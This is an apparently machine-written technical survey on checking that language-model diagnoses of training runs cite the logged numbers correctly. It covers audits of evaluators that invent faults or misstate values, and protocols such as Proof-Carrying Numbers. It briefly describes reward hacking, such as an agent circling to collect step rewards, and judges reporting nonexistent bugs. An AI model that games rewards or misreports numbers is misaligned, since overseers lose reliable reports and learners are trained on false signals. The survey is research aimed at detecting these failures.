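# Grounding model-written diagnoses in the numbers they describe, and what happens to learning when they are not grounded

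## What a grounded diagnosis is and how it reaches the learner

A grounded diagnosis is a written account of a training run, a simulation or an agent's attempt at a task, in which the factual statements agree with the recorded values. When a robot controller fails to learn, an engineer usually reads the training curves, forms a view of what went wrong and changes a setting. Language models now do some of this reading, and a growing number of systems feed the model's text directly into the next round of training, so a wrong number in the text can change what the system learns.

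Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the policy acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, an untrained policy may never reach it, so designers often add shaped rewards, which are small rewards for progress along the way, such as picking up the key that opens a door.

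### The loop

Each run produces a log that records what each value measures, when it was measured and its unit. A language model, called the evaluator, reads the log or a summary of it and writes a diagnosis of what happened and why, which a reader can split into separate claims. A claim is grounded when the log supports it. The system turns the diagnosis into a learning signal that changes the learner, which may be a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a prompt, a reward function or an agent's stored notes. Before the signal reaches the learner, a checker, either a program or another model, can test whether the claims are grounded. The changed system then runs again and produces a new log.

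In *FARL*, Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind to design reinforcement-learning experiments. Their language model reads learning curves, optimizer statistics and recorded behaviour, proposes an explanation for a failure and predicts what a particular change would do. A controller then trains policies to test the prediction. Jin and colleagues also ran the search without the detailed evidence and the memory of earlier findings. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the resulting design moved the walker an average of 0.1 metres backward, compared with 273 metres forward for the full system. This isn't strong evidence that diagnosis helped, because the reduced search ran on about 8.5 million training steps and the full one on about 1.8 billion.

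### Four routes from text to update

The shortest route boils the diagnosis down to a score and uses the score as reward. A common training method here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt the system samples several answers, scores each of them, and compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $n$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within a limit on how far one update can go. Four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.25, so the first gets +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. (The original form also divides by the spread of the group's scores.) One wrong score changes the average and therefore every answer's advantage.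 If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model to score answers. The model writes a step-by-step critique of each answer, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the verdict becomes the reward. If every answer in the group fails, the method also uses the critique as advice. It shows the critique to the model being trained, asks for revisions and adds some of them to the group.

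A single score per attempt does not show which step earned it. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that in preliminary runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, 59 to 64% of groups had the same outcome throughout and so gave GRPO no signal to learn from. Their method has the model diagnose each of its own finished attempts. Every reported error must name a class, a step and an exact quotation from that step, and an entry counts only if it passes a check against the record. A regression of success on these errors sets the size of the penalty for each class. The method applies the penalty to the steps at fault, with a cap that keeps successful attempts ahead of failed ones. The words of the diagnosis receive no reward or penalty, which removes the most direct incentive to report fewer errors.

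On the second route, the diagnosis stays as text, and a model uses it to rewrite a prompt or a reward function. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe the usual procedure for prompts. A model is asked how the answer should change to improve its evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally to write the new prompt. A naive loop adopts the new prompt without testing it. A validated loop writes several candidates, tries them on held-out questions and keeps the best one only if it beats the old prompt. Reward code can be rewritten in the same way. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, run a short training probe, attach warnings to its metrics and have a model rewrite the reward function. Ordinary training has a step size, which limits how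 far any one signal can move the learner. Melcer and colleagues note that step size is undefined for textual feedback. One false sentence can therefore cause a whole prompt or reward function to be replaced.

Memory acts more slowly. The system stores text and shows it to the model on a later task, without changing the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's prompt and memory among the parts that experience can change, provided the change lasts and alters later behaviour. A bare note such as "the distance bonus does not work" would give a later reader no way to trace the measurement behind it. Jin and colleagues instead store each explanation with its prediction, the outcome and the test conditions, and mark it as supported, suspected, inconclusive or falsified, among other states. They give up to 16 of these entries to the model that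 writes the next designs.

The last route gives the text to a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as student and teacher, but the teacher also sees the feedback. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The student's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then assigns a new probability to each word of the student's answer, without writing an answer of its own. Training moves the student towards those probabilities, which is called distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs). After that, the student no longer needs the feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) distil a complete second attempt, written after a critique, into the policy that makes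 first attempts.

These two designs differ in how vulnerable they are to a bad critique. Song and colleagues score the second attempt against the original task and subtract the average score of the first attempts, so the update does not reinforce a wrong answer that a misleading critique produces. The basic loss of Hübotter and colleagues has no reward term, so the student learns to imitate the teacher even when the feedback has misled it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit, which is that distilling the teacher can be expected to improve the student only if the teacher with feedback is better aligned with the task reward than the student is.

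It is not always obvious which route a system uses. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) traced the updates in Connect Four players trained with language-model help. In one earlier set of runs, the reward turned out to work as a weight on copying a teacher's moves. The paper also found that a reward can strongly influence learning without improving play, so a visible effect on the learner is not evidence that the diagnosis was good.

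### One run, five diagnoses

The following example is invented. A reinforcement-learning run of 500 episodes leaves this log:

| Episodes | Mean shaped reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 251–500 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Five evaluators read it and write:

- (A) "Success rose to 0.40."
- (B) "Success reached 0.81."
- (C) "Shaped reward rose from 0.42 to 0.81, so the task is learned."
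- (D) "Success fell from 0.06 to 0.04, so the last edit did harm."
- (E) "Shaped reward rose while success stayed low, so reward is being collected without finishing the task."

Diagnosis A fails the most basic requirement, that the value exists, because 0.40 appears nowhere in the log. Diagnosis B cites a value that is in the log, 0.81, but the log records it as mean shaped reward, and a value must also belong to the quantity that the sentence names. A value citation can secure both requirements. It is an explicit pointer from a claim to one recorded value, such as "success rate, episodes 251–500, 0.04", and a program can follow the pointer and compare the claim with that value. Rounding, units and derived values need their own rules. The pointer has to include the quantity as well as the number, because a checker that only searched the log for 0.81 would pass diagnosis B.

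Diagnosis D has both of its values right. The success rates correspond to 15 successes in the first block and 10 in the second, and the question is whether a gap of five could be luck. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{250}} \approx 0.02$$

The observed fall is also 0.02, about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Each block would need roughly 950 episodes for the same two rates to lie two standard errors apart. Jin and colleagues' system includes this kind of test. It compares an early and a late window of a run, puts a band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the change, and labels the run as rising, collapsing, at a plateau or inconclusive. For the two blocks here, the band runs from about −0.06 to +0.02 and the label is plateau. They present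 the band as an approximation for diagnosing learning behaviour, and it is rough with only ten successes in a block.

A citation identifies which two values to compare, but someone still has to run this test. For success rates, the only other figure required is the number of episodes. Mean reward is harder to test because its standard error depends on how much reward varies between episodes, which this log doesn't record. The rise from 0.42 to 0.81 is so large that the standard deviation per episode would have to be above 2 for chance to be a serious explanation. Recording the standard deviation in the log would show whether it is that high.

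Diagnosis C fails on inference. Its two numbers are correct and correctly labelled, but its conclusion also assumes that shaped reward measures whether the task gets done. The success column contradicts that assumption, and the diagnosis leaves the column out. Checking citations will not catch this, because it verifies only the values in the text, not the ones the writer omitted. Real systems make cruder inference mistakes. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, an audit of models that answer questions about time series, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe a rationale that correctly reports two amplitudes, 14 and 7.29, and then concludes that the second is larger. They grade factual grounding and validity of inference separately for this reason, and an inference can pass even when its premises are false.

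Diagnosis D has a second defect, which more episodes would not fix. "The last edit did harm" is a causal claim, and testing it takes a comparison run without the edit, because a log of one run cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Jin and colleagues ran such a comparison on a simulated hand that had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. Comparing successful and failed attempts had suggested that a simpler set of inputs might help with the carrying. They removed seven input features, kept the reward, learner, settings, budget and random seeds the same, and trained again. Contrary to the prediction, the simpler version carried the object in 38% of episodes and the original in 60%. The size of the gap means little, because one round earlier the original design's final success had varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 51 percentage points. New training settings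 in the next round took both versions above 90% success.

Their standard for calling a causal explanation supported is fairly low. The changed design must have a higher mean and win a strict majority of paired comparisons, and two pairs can be enough. With two pairs, a change that has no effect would win both by chance about one time in four.

Verified quotations leave the same gap. Zhu and colleagues asked a separate language model to mark the decisive error in each failed attempt, without seeing the penalties, and checked how high their method had ranked that step. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.494. A method that always ranked the decisive step first would score 1, and random ranking scores 0.266. The result is clearly better than chance, and about the same as always ranking the decisive step second. Because the judge was also a language model, the score measures agreement about the causes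 of failure and does not establish what those causes were.

The log does support diagnosis E. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, ten successes in 250 episodes account for only 0.04 of the 0.81 mean, and the rest came from something else. Wang and colleagues use a rule that would flag this second block: mean shaped reward above 0.5 with success below 0.2. In one of their own runs, a reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, with a success rate of about 5%. But they call the rule a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking", which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but not yet to open the door can produce the same numbers. One of the designs that Jin and colleagues tried on such a key-and-door task succeeded in 8% of episodes early on and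 in 99.5% halfway through its training. Diagnosis E is true whether the agent is reward hacking or still learning, because it is a narrow claim. A diagnosis such as "The reward function is broken, remove the key bonus" would need the causal evidence that diagnosis D lacks.

The five requirements are that the value exists, it belongs to the named quantity, the difference is more than noise, the inference is valid, and the causal account is right. Citing a value secures the first two and helps with the third. Diagnoses C and D would pass a citation check with every pointer correct.

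### Where the idea comes from

The loop's components were developed before the loop itself. Researchers on data-to-text generation, in which a program writes prose from a table, needed a way to tell whether the prose matched the table. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush used basketball box scores and game summaries. They trained a second model to extract records from the generated summary, each with a player or team, a number and the type of statistic, and looked the records up in the box score. This method covers the faults in diagnoses A and B, but the extraction step makes errors of its own.

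Later work made the writer supply the evidence. In 2022 Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, trained a model to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from documents, which a program can check against the source. They warned that a claim with supporting evidence may still be false. In the same year Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques, at first to help people find flaws in summaries. By 2023 systems were using such texts to make updates without a person reading them. Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion kept an agent's written reflections in memory for its next attempt, and Pryzant and colleagues introduced the gradient analogy for rewriting prompts.

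Most of these critiques came without the quotations. Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two, and their quotations are fairly easy to check because an attempt at an ALFWorld task is text, so a quotation can be matched against it exactly. A diagnosis of a numerical log seldom repeats its source exactly. It rounds 0.8137 to 0.81, turns a rate into a percentage, or reports a difference that isn't in the log.

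## Audits of how often models misstate the numbers they describe

An audit of misstatements splits a model's text into claims and compares each claim with the data. Chen and colleagues did this for TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL, two systems that answer questions about time series and give a rationale for each answer. The questions came from six tasks, including forecasting, anomaly detection and the comparison of two series. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged the rationales without seeing the correct answers. It extracted the statements about each series that could be checked against the numbers, merged repeats, and labelled each statement supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. It also graded each rationale as a whole.

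| | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims that the series supports | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Rationales that pass factual grounding | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Rationales that pass inference validity | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Rationales that agree with the system's own answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

About half of the claims were grounded. The rest were either false or could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the series.

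The second row is lower than the first mostly because it counts whole rationales instead of individual claims. A rationale passes factual grounding only if the series supports all its premises. If each claim had the same independent chance $p$ of being grounded, a rationale with $k$ claims would pass with probability $p^k$. At TimeOmni-1's rate of 0.494 per claim, five or six claims bring that down to 2.1%. At TimeOmni-VL's rate, about three claims give 11.2%. These values of $k$ are only illustrative, because real claims are not independent: a model that misreads a series once will often build on the misreading. Under the same assumption, even if 95% of an evaluator's claims are grounded, a diagnosis with ten claims is free of errors only about 60% of the time.

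In a training loop, a checker that discards every diagnosis with an ungrounded claim would therefore discard nearly all of TimeOmni-1's rationales. A checker that deletes only the ungrounded claims would keep about half of the claims, but it could delete the premises of a conclusion and keep the conclusion.

More rationales passed inference validity than factual grounding because the judge assessed inference validity only by whether each key step followed, even if the premises were false. The last row measures only whether the rationale ends at the answer the system then gave, so TimeOmni-VL's 92.2% is little evidence of the quality of its reasoning.

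These grades differ for the rationale that ranked amplitudes of 14 and 7.29 in the wrong order. TimeOmni-1 calculated both amplitudes correctly as maximum minus minimum, 15 − 1 for series A and 7.86 − 0.57 for series B, and its answer, B, matched its mistaken ranking.

In another case, TimeOmni-1 had to choose the size of a series' recurring peaks. It wrote that the peak was 3.2724, at index 72. The series reaches 3.2724 at index 100, and its value at index 72 is 0.2344. A checker that followed a pointer to index 72 would reject this claim. Later in its rationale, TimeOmni-1 favoured "about 3.0", the correct option, but it then submitted "less than 1.0".

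Because the judge was a model, Chen and colleagues had a person label 240 of the claims and 100 of the rationales without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 95.8% of the claims. For whole rationales, they agreed on 98% of the grounding grades, 94% of the consistency grades and 89% of the inference grades. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.97. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain a claim rate near 50%. TimeOmni-1's rate of 2.1% is less certain, because the person and the judge disagreed on 2% of the grounding grades, so it is safer to read that rate as "almost none".

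These rates probably do not apply to the strongest current models, because TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL are specialised systems built on small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and BAGEL-7B. TimeOmni-1 was also trained using GRPO, with rewards for correct answers, the right format and low forecasting error, but no reward for accurate numbers in its rationales. Specialised training raised its accuracy on one set of causal questions from 19% to 68%. Chen and colleagues audited only the finished systems, so it is unclear whether the training raised or lowered the share of grounded claims.

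### Changing the data under the same question

A statement can match its data by luck, or because most series of that kind look alike. One way to test whether an output depends on the data is to change the data and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues did this with four systems, adding ChatTS and Time-MQA to the first two. They altered the series in six ways and left the question and answer options unchanged. The accuracies below are for TimeOmni-VL on pattern recognition, scored against the original answers.

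| Intervention | Effect on the series | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it unchanged | 58.4% |
| Shuffle | Puts the same values in random order | 50.4% |
| Flat | Replaces every value with the mean | 18.6% |
| Noise | Draws random values using the same mean and spread | 51.2% |
| Swap | Substitutes a comparable series from another question | 56.0% |
| Removal | Deletes the series | 58.9% |
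| Zero | Sets every value to zero | 19.4% |

The series affected TimeOmni-VL's answers, even though the model scored slightly higher with no series than with the right one. Among the questions for which it gave a usable answer both times, removing the series changed 48% of the answers. About 20% went from right to wrong and about 20% from wrong to right, so the score hardly changed. The rest of the changed answers went from one wrong answer to another.

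On anomaly detection, removal led three of the systems to call every series normal and ChatTS to call every series anomalous. The three therefore scored 46%, the share of normal series in the test, and ChatTS scored 54%, the share of anomalous ones.

A drop in score can also be misleading, because altering the numbers can change the correct answer. For example, flattening two series makes both ranges zero, so "A has the larger range" is no longer correct. On comparison questions whose answers could be recomputed exactly, TimeOmni-1 scored 41.6% against the original answers and 72.8% against the recomputed ones, so many of its apparent errors were correct for the altered numbers.

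Chen and colleagues applied the interventions to answers and graded the rationales only on the original series. The same design could test an evaluator by giving it the log of a different run and checking whether its diagnosis changes and whether the change is correct.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a paired test of this kind on a judge of agent runs. The runs came from a simulated support desk, and each faulty run was a clean run with one step altered. The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty run and its clean original. Its apparent detection rate for these types, between 34% and 76%, was just the rate at which it flagged clean runs. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four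 types and none of 100 clean runs.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a similar study of medical agents, used 416 faulty runs and six open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download). It reports that judges that saw only the final answer wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. Access to the clinical evidence made the judges much more reliable. Access to the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced the detection of misreported clinical values, already the hardest of the eight error types to detect, by 0.18. This is possibly because the reasoning repeats the wrong value and makes it look established. An evaluator that reads an agent's account of a run next to the log could have the same problem.

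### Frontier models as evaluators

The closest available estimate for frontier models comes from code review, where a model comments on a proposed change to a program. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder review 97 changes from projects at the software company Atlassian. Two researchers checked each of the 143 resulting comments against the changed code, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 32 of the comments (22%) were not grounded in the code.

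They applied a rule as strict as the one for whole rationales, counting a comment as ungrounded if any of its claims was. In their example, a programmer changes how a program fetches a user's record so that it no longer waits for the result. The model warns of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The warning would be sensible for some other code, but this change contains no query.

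By this standard, 78% of the comments passed, compared with 2% and 11% of the time-series rationales. The comparison is only rough, because the comments describe code while the rationales describe numbers, and a text with fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. If we treat the comments as independent, the ungrounded share could be between about 16% and 29% from sampling error alone. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

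*Solver to System* (2026) studies a task closer to diagnosing a simulation. Its agents had to decide whether programs for solving partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow, were valid. An expert then audited 20 cases in which an agent had correctly rejected a corrupted program. Among the ten justifications by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the expert found incorrect claims in four, and a stronger Gemini model acting as judge found them in six. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since four out of ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But all ten verdicts were correct, so rewarding the agent for its verdicts would have reinforced the justifications with false claims as strongly as the others.

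Asking a model for a diagnosis can produce errors. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The models often rejected correct code, and they misjudged more of it when the prompt demanded explanations and corrections. An evaluator that has to say what went wrong in every run, even when nothing did, is in much the same position.

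In a manual analysis of eight models, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 33% of the wrongful rejections to invented faults. The models' output criticised statements that were not in the function, or listed requirements as missing when the code met them.

Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The group included agents whose job was to attack the finding.

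Some audits report much better figures. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a model judged how agents handled retail and airline requests. People checked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 89.3%. They also reviewed all 131 cases in which an agent had reached the right result by improper means, and found that 92 to 95% of the judge's flags in those cases were right.

### Right place, wrong reason

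*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits of critiques, counts badly explained errors separately from false alarms. Open-weight models judged agents step by step on customer-support and data-analysis tasks, and three experienced data scientists then rated 1,131 critiques of steps that the judges had flagged. They called 555 of the critiques (49%) "spot on". In 289 (26%), the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in 287 (25%), it should not have flagged the step at all. On a trial batch that all three rated, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.78.

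The middle group matters most for value citations. Each of those critiques pointed to a step where something had gone wrong, so a checker that verified only the pointer would have passed it. But a system that used the explanation to revise a prompt would have relied on a bad account of the error.

Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge agreed with people on about 88% of locations and 65% of explanations. Those figures match one favourable combination, Qwen3 judging a Qwen3 agent on customer support. Across all its critiques, the same judge found the right place in 87% and was spot on in 60%. Reasoning effort made a larger difference. Going from high to low effort reduced the share of GPT-OSS-120B's critiques that were spot on from 58% to 35%, and raised the share that were wrong to flag the step from 16% to 41%.

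Part of the error rate comes from the set-up. The judges were prompted to report any error, including inefficiency, and saw only the steps up to the one in question, while the human raters saw the whole run. The raters also looked only at flagged runs and flagged steps, so the audit measures how often a critique is right and leaves out errors that every judge missed. A judge could therefore do well by flagging only the most obvious mistakes.

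A critique can also fail by having no clear target, and human reviewers make many such criticisms too. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) examined 60 reviews of papers rejected by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Annotators marked 168 criticisms that seemed to dispute something the paper claimed, but could find the disputed claim for only 120 of them.

Ou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, which newer models have since surpassed. All four did worse than human experts at matching a reviewer's criticism to the claim it disputed. When the models wrote their own criticisms of a given claim, GPT-4o judged more than 80% of them to be different from the reviewer's. A different criticism is not necessarily wrong, but Ou and colleagues read the criticisms and found many of them generic. In a few, the model denied that the paper discussed the claim at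 all.

The experts also disagreed with each other about how well founded the criticisms were. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was below 0.2, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Chen and colleagues' study, the person and the judge agreed on almost 96% of numerical claims. Checking whether a log supports a number is a much narrower task than judging whether a criticism is fair, and audits can do it far more reliably.

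Ou and colleagues also asked the models to make the reviewers' criticisms more specific. In some revisions, GPT-4o dropped the line number or quotation that tied the criticism to the paper. A second model that rewrites a diagnosis before the learner receives it could drop value citations in the same way, which is a reason to check the final text as well as the first draft.

### From misstatement to harm

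*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) raised the problem of invented faults before these audits did. It describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to criticise code. CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented many more bugs and made many more trivial complaints, even though it attached each comment to a quotation from the code. Training lowered the rate of invented bugs compared with ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT invented fewer than CriticGPT did alone.

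McAleese and colleagues compared critics using contractors' ratings on a seven-point scale. The later audits count ungrounded comments or unjustified flags directly, with rates such as 22% for code review and 25% in Counsel. The audits use different tasks and definitions, so their results can't be read as a trend.

CriticGPT's results also show why the lowest rate of misstatement may not be best for a learner. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. An evaluator could get a perfect grounding score by writing one safe sentence per run, but the learner would get almost nothing from it. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which balance between the two would train the best model, because finding out would have required a separate training loop for each balance, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs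 would lead to better models, but warned that consistent biases in the critiques could make training worse.

Evidence on how grounding relates to usefulness is limited. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected developers' reactions to 557 review comments in daily use, and 66% were thumbs-up. The share was only slightly higher, between 67% and 72%, among comments their automatic judges considered grounded. Developers may dislike a comment for being trivial or badly timed even when it is true.

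Pisupati and colleagues had a judge review each action of a customer-support agent running on GPT-5-mini. The judge could ask for one retry, with its critique added to the agent's context. They varied the examples of earlier critiques in the judge's prompt and ran all 115 tasks ten times for each version. Twenty "spot on" examples improved the agent's average reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Bad examples, or an even mixture of good and bad ones, brought no significant improvement. The experiment did not control whether the judge's new critiques were true, and it changed no model's weights, so it does not measure how much a false critique harms a learner.

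## Formal rules for citing values and checking them by program

When an evaluator writes free text, a checker must first work out which recorded value each number refers to. If the evaluator has to cite its values, it does that work instead. The requirement can range from a line in the prompt to a strict format in which the evaluator never writes a number itself.

### Prompts, tags and placeholders

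The loosest kind of rule is an instruction in a prompt. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time series, includes this one: "Every assertion must cite specific figures, statistics, or rankings from the data." An invented figure satisfies that wording as well as a real one, so diagnosis A, "Success rose to 0.40", would comply.

A structured output records each claim in named fields, such as quantity, time and value, with a pointer to the log. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, use a simple version in a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The writing model tags every sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log. A program compares the number with the log and accepts a difference of up to 5%. It drops any claim that has a malformed tag or that the model marked as having no source. Across 15 papers, 627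 of 639 numerical claims passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a description of a graphics processor, and at most four were real mismatches.

The pass rate is high partly because the rule is lenient. The program searches up to three lines on either side of the cited one and does not check what the numbers measure. In the running example, both values for episodes 251–500 are on the same line, so "Success reached 0.81" would pass with a correct line number, even though 0.81 is the value of the other measure. To prevent this error, the pointer has to lead to a single cell. The 5% margin can also let through a claim that gets the direction of change wrong. If success rose from 0.80 to 0.83, the claim that it fell from 0.83 to 0.80 would pass, because each wrong value is within 5% of the right one.

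*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that uses placeholders so that the model doesn't type values itself. The model receives the data as named fields and writes a field's name in double braces where its value belongs. A program then substitutes the stored value. An evaluator would write "Success fell to" followed by a field name such as `late.success_rate`, and the learner would receive "Success fell to 0.04".

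Diagnosis A is then impossible as long as the model uses a placeholder, because no field holds 0.40. Diagnosis B is still possible, since the model can write "Success reached" and then name the reward field. Such errors seem to be rare, at least with clearly named data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99.5% of them correct in context, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also added references afterwards by searching the finished text for each field's value, but only 35% and 46% of those were correct. The same number often appears in several fields of a box score, and the search cannot determine which one the writer meant.

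Sometimes the program cannot fill a placeholder. This happened in 2 to 3% of the short biographies that GPT-4 wrote with two examples in its prompt. The program prints "undefined" in such cases, which makes the failure easy to detect.

A wrong reference that still resolves is harder to notice. In a study with 60 participants, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues planted errors by swapping one field for another with a similar value. Readers who could see the source of each number decided 20% faster whether a summary was correct, but were no better at finding the errors. The researchers also warn that the words around a correct reference may still be wrong.

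### Proof-Carrying Numbers

SymGen has no rule for a number that the model types without a placeholder. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol that gives every number a status. The model may type numbers itself, but a separate program decides which ones to show as verified.

The data source first supplies a set $C$ of stored claims. A stored claim is a record of one value, not a statement in a diagnosis:

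$$c = \langle \text{id}, \text{indicator}, \text{entity}, \text{time}, v^*, u, m \rangle$$

The indicator is the quantity, $v^*$ is the reference value, $u$ is its unit, and $m$ holds extra information such as the dataset version. For the late success rate in the running example, the record could be ⟨c4, success rate, run 1, episodes 251–500, 0.04, fraction, log version 1⟩.

Where the text needs that number, the model writes a token with three parts: the id of a stored claim, the number to display and, optionally, the matching rule to use. Solatorio calls a number without a token bare. The program converts the displayed number into the unit of the stored claim, which gives $\hat{v}$, and compares it with $v^*$ under one of four rules:

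- **Exact:** $\hat{v} = v^*$.
- **Rounded to $d$ decimals:** $\text{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$.
- **Alias:** $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$ for some scale $s$ in an agreed set, so that "5.7K" can match 5,700.
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** $|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|)$, and the token includes a word such as "about". Here $\delta$ is an absolute margin and $\rho$ a relative one.

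A policy $\Pi$ lists the matching rules an application allows. The program computes $R(t, c; \Pi)$, which is 1 if token $t$ matches stored claim $c$ under any allowed rule and 0 otherwise. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and matching to one decimal place for economic growth. Exact matching suits few training logs, because it can reject sensible rounding. In the sample implementation, the stored growth rate is 5.69201612823412%, and the program attaches a warning when the model writes 5.69%.

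Three of Solatorio's results matter most for a training loop:

- **Soundness:** if the program marks a token as verified, some $c$ in $C$ has $R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$. This holds because the program gives the mark only after it has found such a match.
- **Fail-closed behaviour:** a number stays unverified if it has no id, if its id does not exist, or if its value fails the allowed rules. Unverified is the default, and only a match can change it.
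- **Monotonicity:** if $\Pi_1$ is stricter than $\Pi_2$, every token that is verified under $\Pi_1$ is also verified under $\Pi_2$. Any match that the stricter policy allows, the looser one allows too.

The proofs are short because the results largely restate how the program works. The results are useful in practice because none of them requires trust in the model. The program computes the mark from the token, so a model cannot get the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified".

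Monotonicity depends on what "stricter" means. It holds when the looser policy keeps all of the stricter policy's rules and adds more. It can fail when a looser-sounding policy replaces rounding to one decimal with rounding to whole numbers. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 both round to 5.5 at one decimal, but they round to 5 and 6 as whole numbers.

### What a match leaves open

Soundness guarantees that a stored claim matches the number, but not that the surrounding sentence is about that claim. The record contains an indicator, an entity and a time, but the four rules compare only values and units. In Diagnosis B, the model could bind 0.81 to the stored claim for shaped reward and write it after "Success reached", and the number would still receive the mark.

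Errors of this kind are common in papers that AI research agents write. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 such papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. In 47 of the 53 (81% after weighting for how they drew the sample), the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. One paper gave a standard deviation from a different run as a method's error. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching value in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. A checker that looked for the value anywhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

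Meng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a paper from another research system reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The system had computed that number, but as an internal metric.

If the text has no pointers, a program can compare the words around a number with the labels of the values that match it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues score each match as

$$s = \frac{|W \cap E|}{\sqrt{|W \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|W|}}$$

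where $W$ is the set of content words near the number and $E$ the set of words in the label and file path of the recorded value. The score has to reach 0.12. For diagnosis B, $W$ is {success, reached} and $E$ might be {mean, shaped, reward, episodes}. They share no words, so the score is 0 and the number fails. For the 0.81 in diagnosis C, $W$ is {shaped, reward, rose, task, learned}. Two words overlap out of seven in total, which gives $2/\sqrt{7 \times 5} \approx 0.34$, a pass. But a sentence that mentions both reward and success could pass with the two values swapped.

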